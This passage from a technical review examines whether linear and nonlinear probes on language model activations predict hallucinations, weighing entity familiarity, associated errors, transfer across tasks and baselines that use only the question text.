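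However, they had counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer when they calculated the direction. Some of the difference between the two averages may come from questions the model was about to decline, in which case the low scores partly result from how the direction was calculated. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) checked for a similar problem in Llama 3.2 3B by removing refusals from the evaluation. About 83% of the probe's advantage over classifiers that use only the prompt remained, so in that model most of the signal separates correct from incorrect attempted answers. Neither result shows whether the signal causes the refusals.

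Fame could also explain the most extreme scores. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. Some of the wrong answers with high scores were near misses about well-known people, such as 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

### Problems that take several steps

The trivia direction worked on other subjects with 160 training questions, but it was barely better than chance on GSM8K even with all 48,540.

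Probes trained on GSM8K itself had an accuracy of 65% to 67%, so the activations contain some information about success on these problems that the trivia direction misses. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may rely on different internal checks. The examples in their prompts gave only a final number, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. The models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems this way. The experiment therefore measures whether a probe can predict success on multi-step problems when the model answers immediately, which isn't how people normally use these models for maths.

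Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) let models write out their reasoning and trained probes directly on maths problems. The probes still read activations from before the model had written anything. The most informative results come from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings. The model answered each problem five times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network and a classifier that used only the words in the problem.

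| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Linear probe AUROC | Neural network AUROC | Words-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasons for longer, it solves more problems but the linear probe gets worse at predicting which ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the model represents its chance of success. They argue that the signal is still there at the high setting, but a linear probe can no longer read it well. The neural network's AUROC of 0.76 shows that a nonlinear probe can.

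Much of the decline has a simpler explanation. The words-only classifier also gets worse, by 0.10 compared with 0.14 for the linear probe, even though the problems stay the same. Longer reasoning lets the model solve many of the problems that look difficult, and the remaining failures may depend on slips in the middle of a long solution, which can't show up in activations from before the solution starts.

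The recovery to 0.76 is also weak evidence, because these AUROCs are averages over three benchmarks, and one of them, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems. At the high setting, the model solved 28 of them (93.3%), so the AUROC there depends on how the probe ranks two failures, and its standard error would be roughly 0.2. If the three benchmarks have equal weight, this alone gives the average a standard error of about 0.07, more than half the gap between the two probes.

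The neural network did much worse than the linear probe in other tests. When the researchers predicted how often the model would solve each problem, rather than whether its most common answer was right, the rank correlation at the high setting was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the neural network. For a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and the neural network 0.56. A nonlinear probe may sometimes recover a signal that a linear one misses, but the result at the high setting needs repeating with more failures.

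Linear probes on the same activations predict how hard a problem is for people much better than they predict the model's own success rate. Their rank correlation with difficulty ratings derived from secondary school students' results was 0.83 to 0.84 at all three settings, while the correlation for the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. As the model improves, it solves more of the problems that students get wrong, so human difficulty predicts its failures less well.

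Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on maths works on code, and results on transfer within maths are mixed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) moved a probe between GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27 across all six comparisons, although the models' numerical precision and the length limit on replies changed along with the problems. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) had better results with a nonlinear probe used during the reasoning to decide whether the model should give up. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the probe trained on GSM8K performed almost as well as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. A probe that reads the reasoning as the model writes it has much more information, which may explain why it transferred better.

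### Reading every token of a long answer

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies a probe to every token of a long answer as the model writes it. A single prediction before the answer is of little use when the answer contains dozens of facts. The model may get the name of a court case right and its date wrong, and at the end of the prompt it has usually not settled which facts it will mention.

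The researchers collected long answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out entities such as names, dates and citations, searched the web for them, and labelled each one as supported or not. If it found too little information, the researchers counted the entity as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test with 904 errors planted in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. The reported scores therefore measure agreement with imperfect labels.

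The probe itself is an ordinary logistic one, which reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. It gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity, and the entity's score is the highest among its tokens:

score of entity = max over its tokens of σ(w·x + b).

The maximum is useful because an error may be confined to one token. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits may be wrong. Training gradually shifts from getting every token right to getting this maximum right.

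The table compares the linear probe with the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty. Two use the probabilities of the tokens the model could write next. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of ten sampled alternatives differ.

| Test data | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Llama 3.1 8B: best uncertainty measure | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Llama 3.3 70B: best uncertainty measure |
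|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| Maths solutions (MATH) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The training data for these probes included long factual answers and short trivia answers, but no HealthBench or MATH questions. Performance did not drop on HealthBench, which is encouraging, but the training questions also covered medicine, so this tests new prompts more than a new subject.

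The MATH and GSM8K results don't necessarily conflict, because the two probes have different information. Obeso and colleagues' probe, tested on MATH, reads a written solution, including any mistakes, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe, which failed on GSM8K, reads only the question. A maths solution has no entities to score, so Obeso and colleagues used the highest score among all its tokens. Longer solutions give the probe more chances to produce a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only solution length would show how much length contributes to the MATH result.

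Like any probe that reads the answer itself, a token-by-token probe can't show that the model knew before answering that it would be wrong. The method targets wrong or invented entities, so it can also miss a false claim that links two real ones, such as a claim that a senator opposed a treaty when he didn't.

Obeso and colleagues also tested transfer between short trivia answers and long answers. On trivia, a probe trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of one trained on trivia. On long answers, a probe trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind one trained on long answers, however many trivia examples it had. The weaker transfer from trivia is unfortunate because short answers are much easier to label.

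They improved the results by training small additional weights inside the language model (LoRA) together with the probe. This raised the AUROC on long factual answers from 0.867 to 0.905 for the 70B model. But the added weights change the activations that the probe reads, so the higher score is weaker evidence of what the original model represents.

Even the improved probes made many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the 70B version caught 72% of hallucinated ones. In another test, the researchers stopped the model whenever a token's score passed 0.5 and replaced its answer with a statement that it didn't know. Llama 3.3 70B then attempted 19.1% of a set of difficult short questions, down from 76.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9% of all questions, but correct answers also fell,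 from about 21% to 10%.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, extended the approach at the interpretability company Goodfire. They used the same collection of questions with Gemma 3 12B, whose answers averaged about 64 checkable claims. One probe finds the claims in the text and another estimates whether each is false. Both use attention to combine information from several tokens, so they are more powerful than linear probes.

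The probe that judges claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked where each claim began and ended. In live use, the system had to find the claims itself and read the activations of a model that had since been trained further. At a fixed threshold, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of all false claims. These figures aren't directly comparable with an AUROC, but they show that a detector with a high validation score can still miss many false claims.

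Prasad and colleagues also used probes to reward the model for correcting or withdrawing false claims. The complete system, which monitored answers and chose the best of 32 possible corrections, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. Gemini graded the training examples and the final answers, so any consistent errors in its judgements would affect both.

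### Which kinds of transfer are established

The evidence is strongest for transfer between different kinds of short factual question, at least in models with 7 billion parameters or more, while results for smaller models are less consistent. Kazei trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about entities of varying popularity) and ConfabQA, a new set that includes obscure facts and events from after the models' training data ends. The probe kept about 81% of its advantage over the majority baseline in Llama 3.2 3B, but the advantage collapsed in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

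The Gemma result matters for Tamoyan and colleagues' study because Gemma 2 2B is also their main model. Their AUROC of 0.896 doesn't imply that the same probe would work on other factual questions, but Kazei's result doesn't prove that it would fail. Kazei used the instruction-tuned version of the model and had only about 800 questions in each set, while Tamoyan and colleagues had about 10,000 training facts. Kazei's comparison also used accuracy, so some of the collapse could be due to a threshold that didn't suit the new questions, as apparently happened with Ministral 8B on cities.

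Training a probe on varied data seems to help it work on new subjects. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets at once raised the AUROC for Mistral 7B by 0.42 on science questions and 0.33 on common-sense questions, neither of which were in the training data. For the older GPT-2 models, the gain was at most 0.05.

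Token-by-token probes trained on long answers transfer well to new prompts and to short answers, but those trained on short answers transfer less well to long ones. Probes that read only the question haven't been shown to transfer from factual recall to multi-step reasoning. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a similar pattern, with probes transferring between similar tasks but failing on qualitatively different ones. That study concluded that models have several separate representations of truthfulness. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found perpendicular directions, which fits this conclusion better than the idea of a single signal for whether the model is about to be right.

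## Separating a familiar name from a correctly recalled fact

A probe that works on new subjects may still detect only how familiar a name is. Language models make more mistakes about rare names whatever the subject, so a probe that detects only rarity will predict many of them. Cheang and colleagues grouped questions about people by how often readers view each person's Wikipedia page. LLaMA-3 8B correctly answered 52% of the questions in the most popular group and 5% in the least popular. In a test with equal numbers of questions from these two groups, 91% of the correct answers but only 34% of the wrong ones would be about popular people. A probe that detected only the group would have an AUROC of 0.79 without any information about particular facts.

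Activations contain information about how often terms appeared in a model's training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) predicted these frequencies from features of one model's internal representations, and the same predictor also worked on another model.

Current models still sometimes claim to recognise a name without correctly recalling facts about it. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 93% of a set of public figures. For those figures, its answers matched Wikidata 97% of the time on age but only 87% on country of residence. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names.

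Before the current work on single facts, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's internal states show signs of familiarity. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, they gave Llama 2 7B the titles of BBC news stories from 2020, which it had probably seen in training, and from 2024, after its release. A small neural network that read the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt told the two sets apart with about 80% accuracy. The researchers matched the sets for length and meaning, but stories from different years still name different people and events, which the network could have used to distinguish them.

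They also predicted whether the model's responses would contain hallucinations, with an average accuracy of 84% across 15 kinds of task. When they predicted Llama's hallucinations from Mistral 7B's activations, accuracy on question answering fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%. Most of what their network detected was therefore not specific to Llama, as we would expect if it relied largely on how rare or difficult the questions were.

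### Familiar names and wrong answers in the Bielik models

Brzezinka's study of the Polish Bielik models measured both familiarity and accuracy. It used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each prompt asked for a one-sentence answer on who or what the name referred to. The probes read the last token of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 graded each model's five answers about each famous athlete.

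| Model | Probe AUROC, famous vs invented athletes | Famous athletes with five correct answers, strict grading | Same, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

When small models failed, they mostly identified the person correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A system that blocked answers about unfamiliar names would miss these errors.

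Invented names may also look unusual as strings of letters, so a probe could detect them by spelling alone. But the probes separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, with an AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000. They also separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, so the invented names are somewhat unusual, but this can't explain the main result.

The familiarity signal also transfers well. A probe trained on one group of people, such as writers, had an AUROC of at least 0.985 on the other two groups at every model size. Transfer between people and cities was sometimes much worse, as low as 0.64, because prompts about people began with "who" and prompts about cities with "what". When Brzezinka used the same neutral wording for writers and cities, a probe trained on writers reached at least 0.999 on cities. A probe trained on cities still did worse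 on writers, at 0.82 to 0.98.

Famous and invented names are so easy to separate that scores on that task can't show whether the signal improves with model size. Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) used 1,200 real entities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The familiarity score's rank correlation with page views was 0.57 in Bielik 11B, 0.35 in Bielik 1.5B, and at most 0.11 in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, which had less specialised training in Polish. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.19 to 0.36, which suggests that the score partly reflects how much the model has read about these entities.

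In the follow-up, Brzezinka also measured how well familiarity alone predicts mistakes. He trained a probe to tell real entities from invented ones, without labels for correct and incorrect answers. The probe predicted Bielik 11B's wrong answers to questions about real entities with an AUROC of 0.76. A similar AUROC from a probe trained on correctness would therefore be weak evidence that the probe had learnt anything about particular facts.

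Brzezinka reports that the familiarity score still helped predict errors after controlling for page views and domain, although another passage in the same paper leaves this open. Even if it did help, page views are only a rough measure of how often a name appeared in training, so the probe may just be a better measure of familiarity. Researchers could check this by counting mentions directly in the public training data of the OLMo models, as *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

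### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Familiarity is least useful for predicting errors when the model has learned a lot about an entity but gives the wrong attribute. Cheang and colleagues studied these errors using 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses or dates of birth.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues divided wrong answers into two kinds. An associated hallucination depends on a strong learned link to the entity in the question, while an unassociated hallucination does not. The earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), illustrates this with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", for which the correct answer is Honolulu. "Chicago" would be an associated hallucination because Obama's name often appears with that city, and "Tokyo" would be an unassociated one.

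The revised version's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is false. He taught law there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the answer is a good example of an associated error.

To sort the wrong answers, the researchers ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with attention to the entity's name blocked. They then compared the two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

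JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/M) weighted by P, or of log(Q/M) weighted by Q. With base-2 logarithms, JS ranges from 0 when P and Q are identical to 1 when they have no tokens in common.

Suppose only two cities are possible. If blocking attention to "Barack Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 20%, the divergence is 0.40. If it lowers the probability from 40% to 30%, the divergence is only 0.008. Cheang and colleagues labelled an error associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

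LLaMA-3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. The researchers trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of hallucination from correct answers, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. They repeated this with five random splits and also tested two measures that don't use internal activations.

| Measure for LLaMA-3 8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
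|---|---|---|
| Probe on the entity's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last-token probe performed best on both kinds of error, but it did much worse on associated errors than on unassociated ones. Mistral 7B showed the same gap, with AUROCs of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. Page views, which contain no information about the model, separated unassociated errors from correct answers nearly as well as the probes did, but were useless for associated errors.

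A high overall score can hide this weakness because unassociated errors are much more common. They made up 84% of LLaMA's errors. If a single probe had the same AUROCs as the two last-token probes, its overall AUROC would be

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89.

Page views alone would give about 0.81 by the same calculation. The probe's estimated 0.89 is probably optimistic, because training on both kinds of error together lowered the AUROC for unassociated errors from about 0.9 to 0.8. Still, it is close to the 0.896 that Tamoyan and colleagues reported for Gemma 2 2B. The models, facts and labels differ, but the comparison shows that a probe can score this high and still be poor at detecting errors about familiar entities.

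Associated hallucinations are also more common for popular people. In the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated hallucinations made up almost a third of the errors. Famous subjects probably make up a larger share of people's questions than of a Wikidata sample, so a detector that relies on familiarity may do worse in ordinary use than on a benchmark full of obscure names.

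### How much the labels determine the result

Some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers follows from how Cheang and colleagues labelled errors. They labelled an error as associated if blocking attention to the name had a large effect, so these errors depend on attention to the name by definition.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two other interventions. Corrupting the vectors at the entity's name, or the vector at the last token, also had a large effect on correct answers and associated errors, and a smaller one on unassociated errors. But information from the name can reach the last token only through attention, so if blocking that route changes the output, corrupting the vectors at the name will usually change it too. That intervention is therefore not very independent of the labels.

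The vectors at the name itself are better evidence because the model computes them before any information moves to the last token. On average, they were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The difference in page views also comes from outside the model.

The labels don't make a low AUROC inevitable, because two answers can both depend on the name and still produce different activations. But the labels select errors that resemble correct answers in one respect, which removes a cue that a probe could otherwise use. Blocking attention also tends to have a larger effect when the model was confident, so the labels probably select confident errors. That would help explain why the answer's probability fails to identify them.

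A fairer comparison would match associated errors with correct answers that had the same divergence. The experiment set a minimum divergence for associated errors but not for correct answers, so many correct answers must depend on the name less than any associated error does. Some of the probe's AUROC of 0.69 could come from detecting this difference.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found a similar weakness without using attention to label errors. They created profiles of 20,000 fictional people and linked surnames to attributes such as birth city. The surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise they chose it at random. They trained small language models on some of the profiles and tested several ways to detect false answers, including linear probes. Detection became much worse as ρ increased. When the link is strong, a model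 can confidently guess the birth city of someone outside its training data from the surname, and that guess resembles a fact it has learnt.

The same trend appeared on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Detection was worst when the entities in the question and the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. In the group with the most overlap, most methods did little better than chance. These questions may also differ in other ways, but the experiment with fictional people changed only the strength of the link.

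Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, also found that strong associations don't distinguish errors from correct answers. In one example, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and then rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway. Across a set of questions about scientists, the researchers measured how much more often a model mentioned a keyword when describing one candidate than when describing the other. The average difference was 0.34 for questions it got wrong and 0.32 for those it got right.

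These results support the claim that strong associations make errors hard to detect, but they don't show that activations contain no information about correctness. Cheang and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper that models do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states. In their July 2026 revision, they conclude that hidden states "mainly" reflect recall. The revised conclusion fits the data better, because the last-token probe's AUROC on associated errors is 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), well above chance.

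That probe also read only the last layer, and a middle layer might have done better. But some of the probe's success could come from detecting the relation, since Cheang and colleagues don't report balancing the four relations.

### Training models to refuse

If the two kinds of error leave different traces, it should be easier to train a model to refuse questions that lead to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one copy of LLaMA-3 8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and another to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated errors. They also trained both copies to give the model's original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right.

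| Trained to refuse | Refusals on new unassociated errors | Refusals on new associated errors | Refusals on questions originally answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | Not stated in the text |

Each copy was better at refusing the kind of question it was trained on, but the success rates were 82% and 33%. The first copy refused associated errors no more often than questions the model had originally got right. With 200 questions in each group, the difference between 28% and 29.5% is well within sampling error. The copy had apparently learnt to refuse when it had little information about a person, which didn't help it identify wrong answers about people it had plenty of information on.

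The 33% is harder to interpret without the second copy's refusal rate on correct answers. If that rate was also about 33%, the training did not teach it to tell wrong answers from correct ones. The experiment also used only one fine-tuning method and one pass through the data, so a different method might do better. However, in models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues also found that refusal training worked less well as the link between surnames and attributes became stronger.

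### Comparing 0.69 with 0.93

Brzezinka's experiment measured something different from Cheang and colleagues', so its AUROC of 0.93 for separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes does not necessarily contradict their results.

| | Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3 8B | Brzezinka, Bielik 11B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One relation, such as the person's mother | Who the athlete is |
| What counts as an error | A wrong answer that depends strongly on the name | At least one of five answers fails lenient grading |
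| Cases in the comparison | 200 correct and 200 wrong in each test set | 33 correct and 9 wrong in total |
| Layer | Last | Best of all layers |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.93 |

With only nine athletes in the smaller class, each one accounts for 11% of the AUROC. The standard error is about 0.05, before allowing for the choice of the best layer. The AUROC also depends on the grading threshold. If an athlete counts as correct with four good answers out of five, four of the nine change class and the AUROC drops to 0.81. Results for smaller models range from 0.58 to 0.90, even when both classes have at least eight athletes.

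The athletes also differ in how famous they are. Bielik 11B's familiarity score rises with popularity even among real entities, so a probe could separate Lewandowski from a less famous Olympic medallist by detecting a difference in familiarity. The prompt also doesn't ask for a particular fact, so any detail the model adds can make the answer wrong. Even a reliable AUROC of 0.93 would therefore only show that the probe predicts mistakes about an athlete in general.

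Cheang and colleagues' score is the better estimate of how hard associated errors are to detect, because it comes from many more cases and from specific questions. A probe could probably do better, since they tried only one layer.

### What a probe for single facts must show

A probe that detects more than familiarity has to distinguish known from forgotten facts about the same entity. Researchers can test this by pairing each known fact about an entity with each forgotten one and counting how often the probe gives the known fact a higher score. A probe that detects only familiarity gives both facts the same score, so it gets 50%, the same as guessing. Researchers could run this test on Tamoyan and colleagues' data for Gemma 2 2B, which include both known and forgotten facts for 1,865 entities.

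A probe could still score above 50% by detecting only the relation. If the model usually knows a film's country but not its director, the probe can rank the country higher for every film. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives another reason to control for the relation. Its central hypothesis is that the relation in a question affects whether a model refuses or invents an answer, even when the entity doesn't exist.

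A stricter test would use pairs of entities with opposite patterns. Suppose the model knows film A's director but not its country, and film B's country but not its director. A linear probe that detects only the entity's familiarity and the relation has to add the two:

score = familiarity of entity + score for relation.

In this invented example, film A has a familiarity of 2 and film B has a familiarity of 1. The probe adds 1 for a director and 0 for a country.

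| Fact | Probe's score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Film A, director | 2 + 1 = 3 | Known |
| Film A, country | 2 + 0 = 2 | Forgotten |
| Film B, director | 1 + 1 = 2 | Forgotten |
| Film B, country | 1 + 0 = 1 | Known |

The probe ranks film A's facts correctly and film B's incorrectly. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because any preference for one relation will be right for one film and wrong for the other. A probe that uses only these two features therefore gets exactly 50% on such pairs. To do better, it must use information in the activations that depends on the combination of entity and relation.

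This test would also exclude relations that are almost always known under the labelling rule, probably including release years, because no film would have the opposite pattern. The two films should have similar page views, because fame may help a model more with some relations than with others. A classifier given only the prompt's text would be a useful comparison here too.

Researchers should report the probe's performance on associated errors separately from its performance on other errors. A probe that detects recall of single facts should give a low score to a question about Obama's birthplace if the model is about to answer "Chicago", and a high score to a question about his wife if it is about to answer "Michelle". LLaMA's 1,406 associated hallucinations would be enough for a useful test, provided researchers balance the relations, choose the layer on separate data and test the probe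 on people who don't appear in its training set.

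## Checking whether the probe reads the model's own knowledge

A probe that ranks known facts above forgotten ones about the same film is detecting more than a familiar name, but it may not be detecting anything specific to the model. Articles about *Inception* probably mention Christopher Nolan far more often than the country that produced the film, so most models trained on the web are more likely to know the director. The probe could be picking up this general pattern rather than what Gemma itself knows.

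Three rival explanations could account for a probe's success, and each has its own baseline.

| Rival explanation | Baseline | What a probe that beats it has detected |
|---|---|---|
| The question looks hard | A classifier that reads only the text of the question | Something the classifier can't get from the wording |
| Any model would find it hard | An external probe, which predicts this model's success from another model's activations | Something specific to this model |
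| The output already shows the uncertainty | The answer's probability, or the output margin (the difference between the logits of two competing answers) | Something the output scores don't contain |

Only strong results for the first two baselines are evidence against the probe reading the model's own knowledge. Uncertainty in a model's output is still that model's uncertainty, so a strong result for the third baseline just means that researchers can detect it without the activations.

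### Questions that look hard

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how much of a probe's success the question alone can explain. (The paper first appeared as *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models*.) They converted each question to a vector with sBERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on the vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier's input contained no information about Llama, and sBERT is too small to know many facts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an embedding classifier for the same purpose in their transfer tests.

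Seo and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier, a small neural network, on Llama's activations from before it answered. The table gives results for ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts in 31 domains, and Explain, which asks for a description of something.

| Questions | Subjects in the test | AUROC from question text | AUROC from Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Same as in training | 0.826 | 0.888 |
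| ParaRel | New | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Explain | Same as in training | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain | New | 0.619 | 0.686 |

On familiar ParaRel subjects, the text classifier came within about 0.06 of the probe, and for Llama 3 70B the difference was 0.03. Llama 3 8B gets nearly everything right in some ParaRel domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so a classifier that recognises the domain can do very well. On new subjects, the probe lost about half its advantage over chance. A classifier can also use the type of question. In Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, the model got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but 40% of those with a numerical answer.

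Seo and colleagues subtract the text classifier's score from the probe's and treat the difference as self-awareness. This is hard to justify because two classifiers can reach the same score for different reasons. If both had an AUROC of 0.75, the subtraction would give zero self-awareness, even if the text classifier relied on the subject and the probe relied on how strongly the model had retrieved an answer. A more informative test gives one classifier both the text features and the activations, and measures how much the activations improve its performance.

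The result also depends on the model. Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four classifiers that had no access to activations. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers to PopQA questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than this baseline, while the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 4.4 points better. Model size doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the probe for the larger Qwen3-4B beat its baseline by just 5.8 points. Kazei suggests that post-training may matter. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had answered confidently but wrongly, and the Qwen3 report describes nothing similar. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two model families, which differ in many other ways.

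On Kazei's own ConfabQA questions, the probe beat the baseline by 2.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but it did 2.5 points worse than the baseline on obscure facts alone. Small advantages should also be treated with some caution because the probe's figure is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers.

### Difficulty and repeated attempts

Kirin (2026) ran the kind of combined test described above in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin kept only responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

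On the first set of questions, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Neither measure accounts for how hard the question is, so the gap is weaker evidence of an internal signal than it appears. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the prompt's length and the number of steps in the proof.

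| Baseline | AUROC of baseline | AUROC with activations added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 |

Adding the question features to the baseline removed about two thirds of the gain, and the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so it could be zero. The two gains aren't perfectly comparable, because Kirin compressed only the activations in the second row but compressed them together with the token probabilities in the first, which left the probabilities with almost no influence on the combined probe. The larger baseline was unusually strong because one of its six features was the correct option, which nobody would have for a new question.

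Kirin then compared right and wrong responses to the same question, so that difficulty was identical for both. The probe gave the right response a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs (confidence interval 64% to 83%), so it had detected something besides difficulty. However, a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 75%, so the information was also in the visible text.

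Much of what the probe detected concerned timing. Across a larger group of 237 pairs, it picked the right response 76% of the time when the wrong one committed to an answer first, and 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may mostly have detected responses that were moving quickly towards an answer. On school maths problems, it picked the right response in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

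Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains why an ordinary AUROC can't separate these possibilities. An AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong attempts, and some of these pairs may come from the same question. If λ is the share that do, then

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions.

Most studies use one attempt per question, so λ is zero and the score depends entirely on comparisons between different questions. In Bulut's study of 192,000 maths solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, predicting each result from the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873, without using any part of the solution. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first few tokens of a solution. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem, which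 is no better than guessing.

This test can't be used on probes that read the end of the prompt, as Tamoyan and colleagues' probe does. The vector there is the same for every attempt at a question, so the AUROC within a question is always 0.5. Such a probe can at most detect how hard the question is for this model, which for a simple fact is close to detecting whether the model knows it. The probe might instead detect difficulty that all models share, and testing for that requires a second model.

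### Predicting one model's success from another

Ji and colleagues found that Mistral's activations predicted Llama 2 7B's hallucinations almost as well as Llama's own did, which suggested that much of the signal is shared between models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this idea by fine-tuning much larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to predict whether each model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects.

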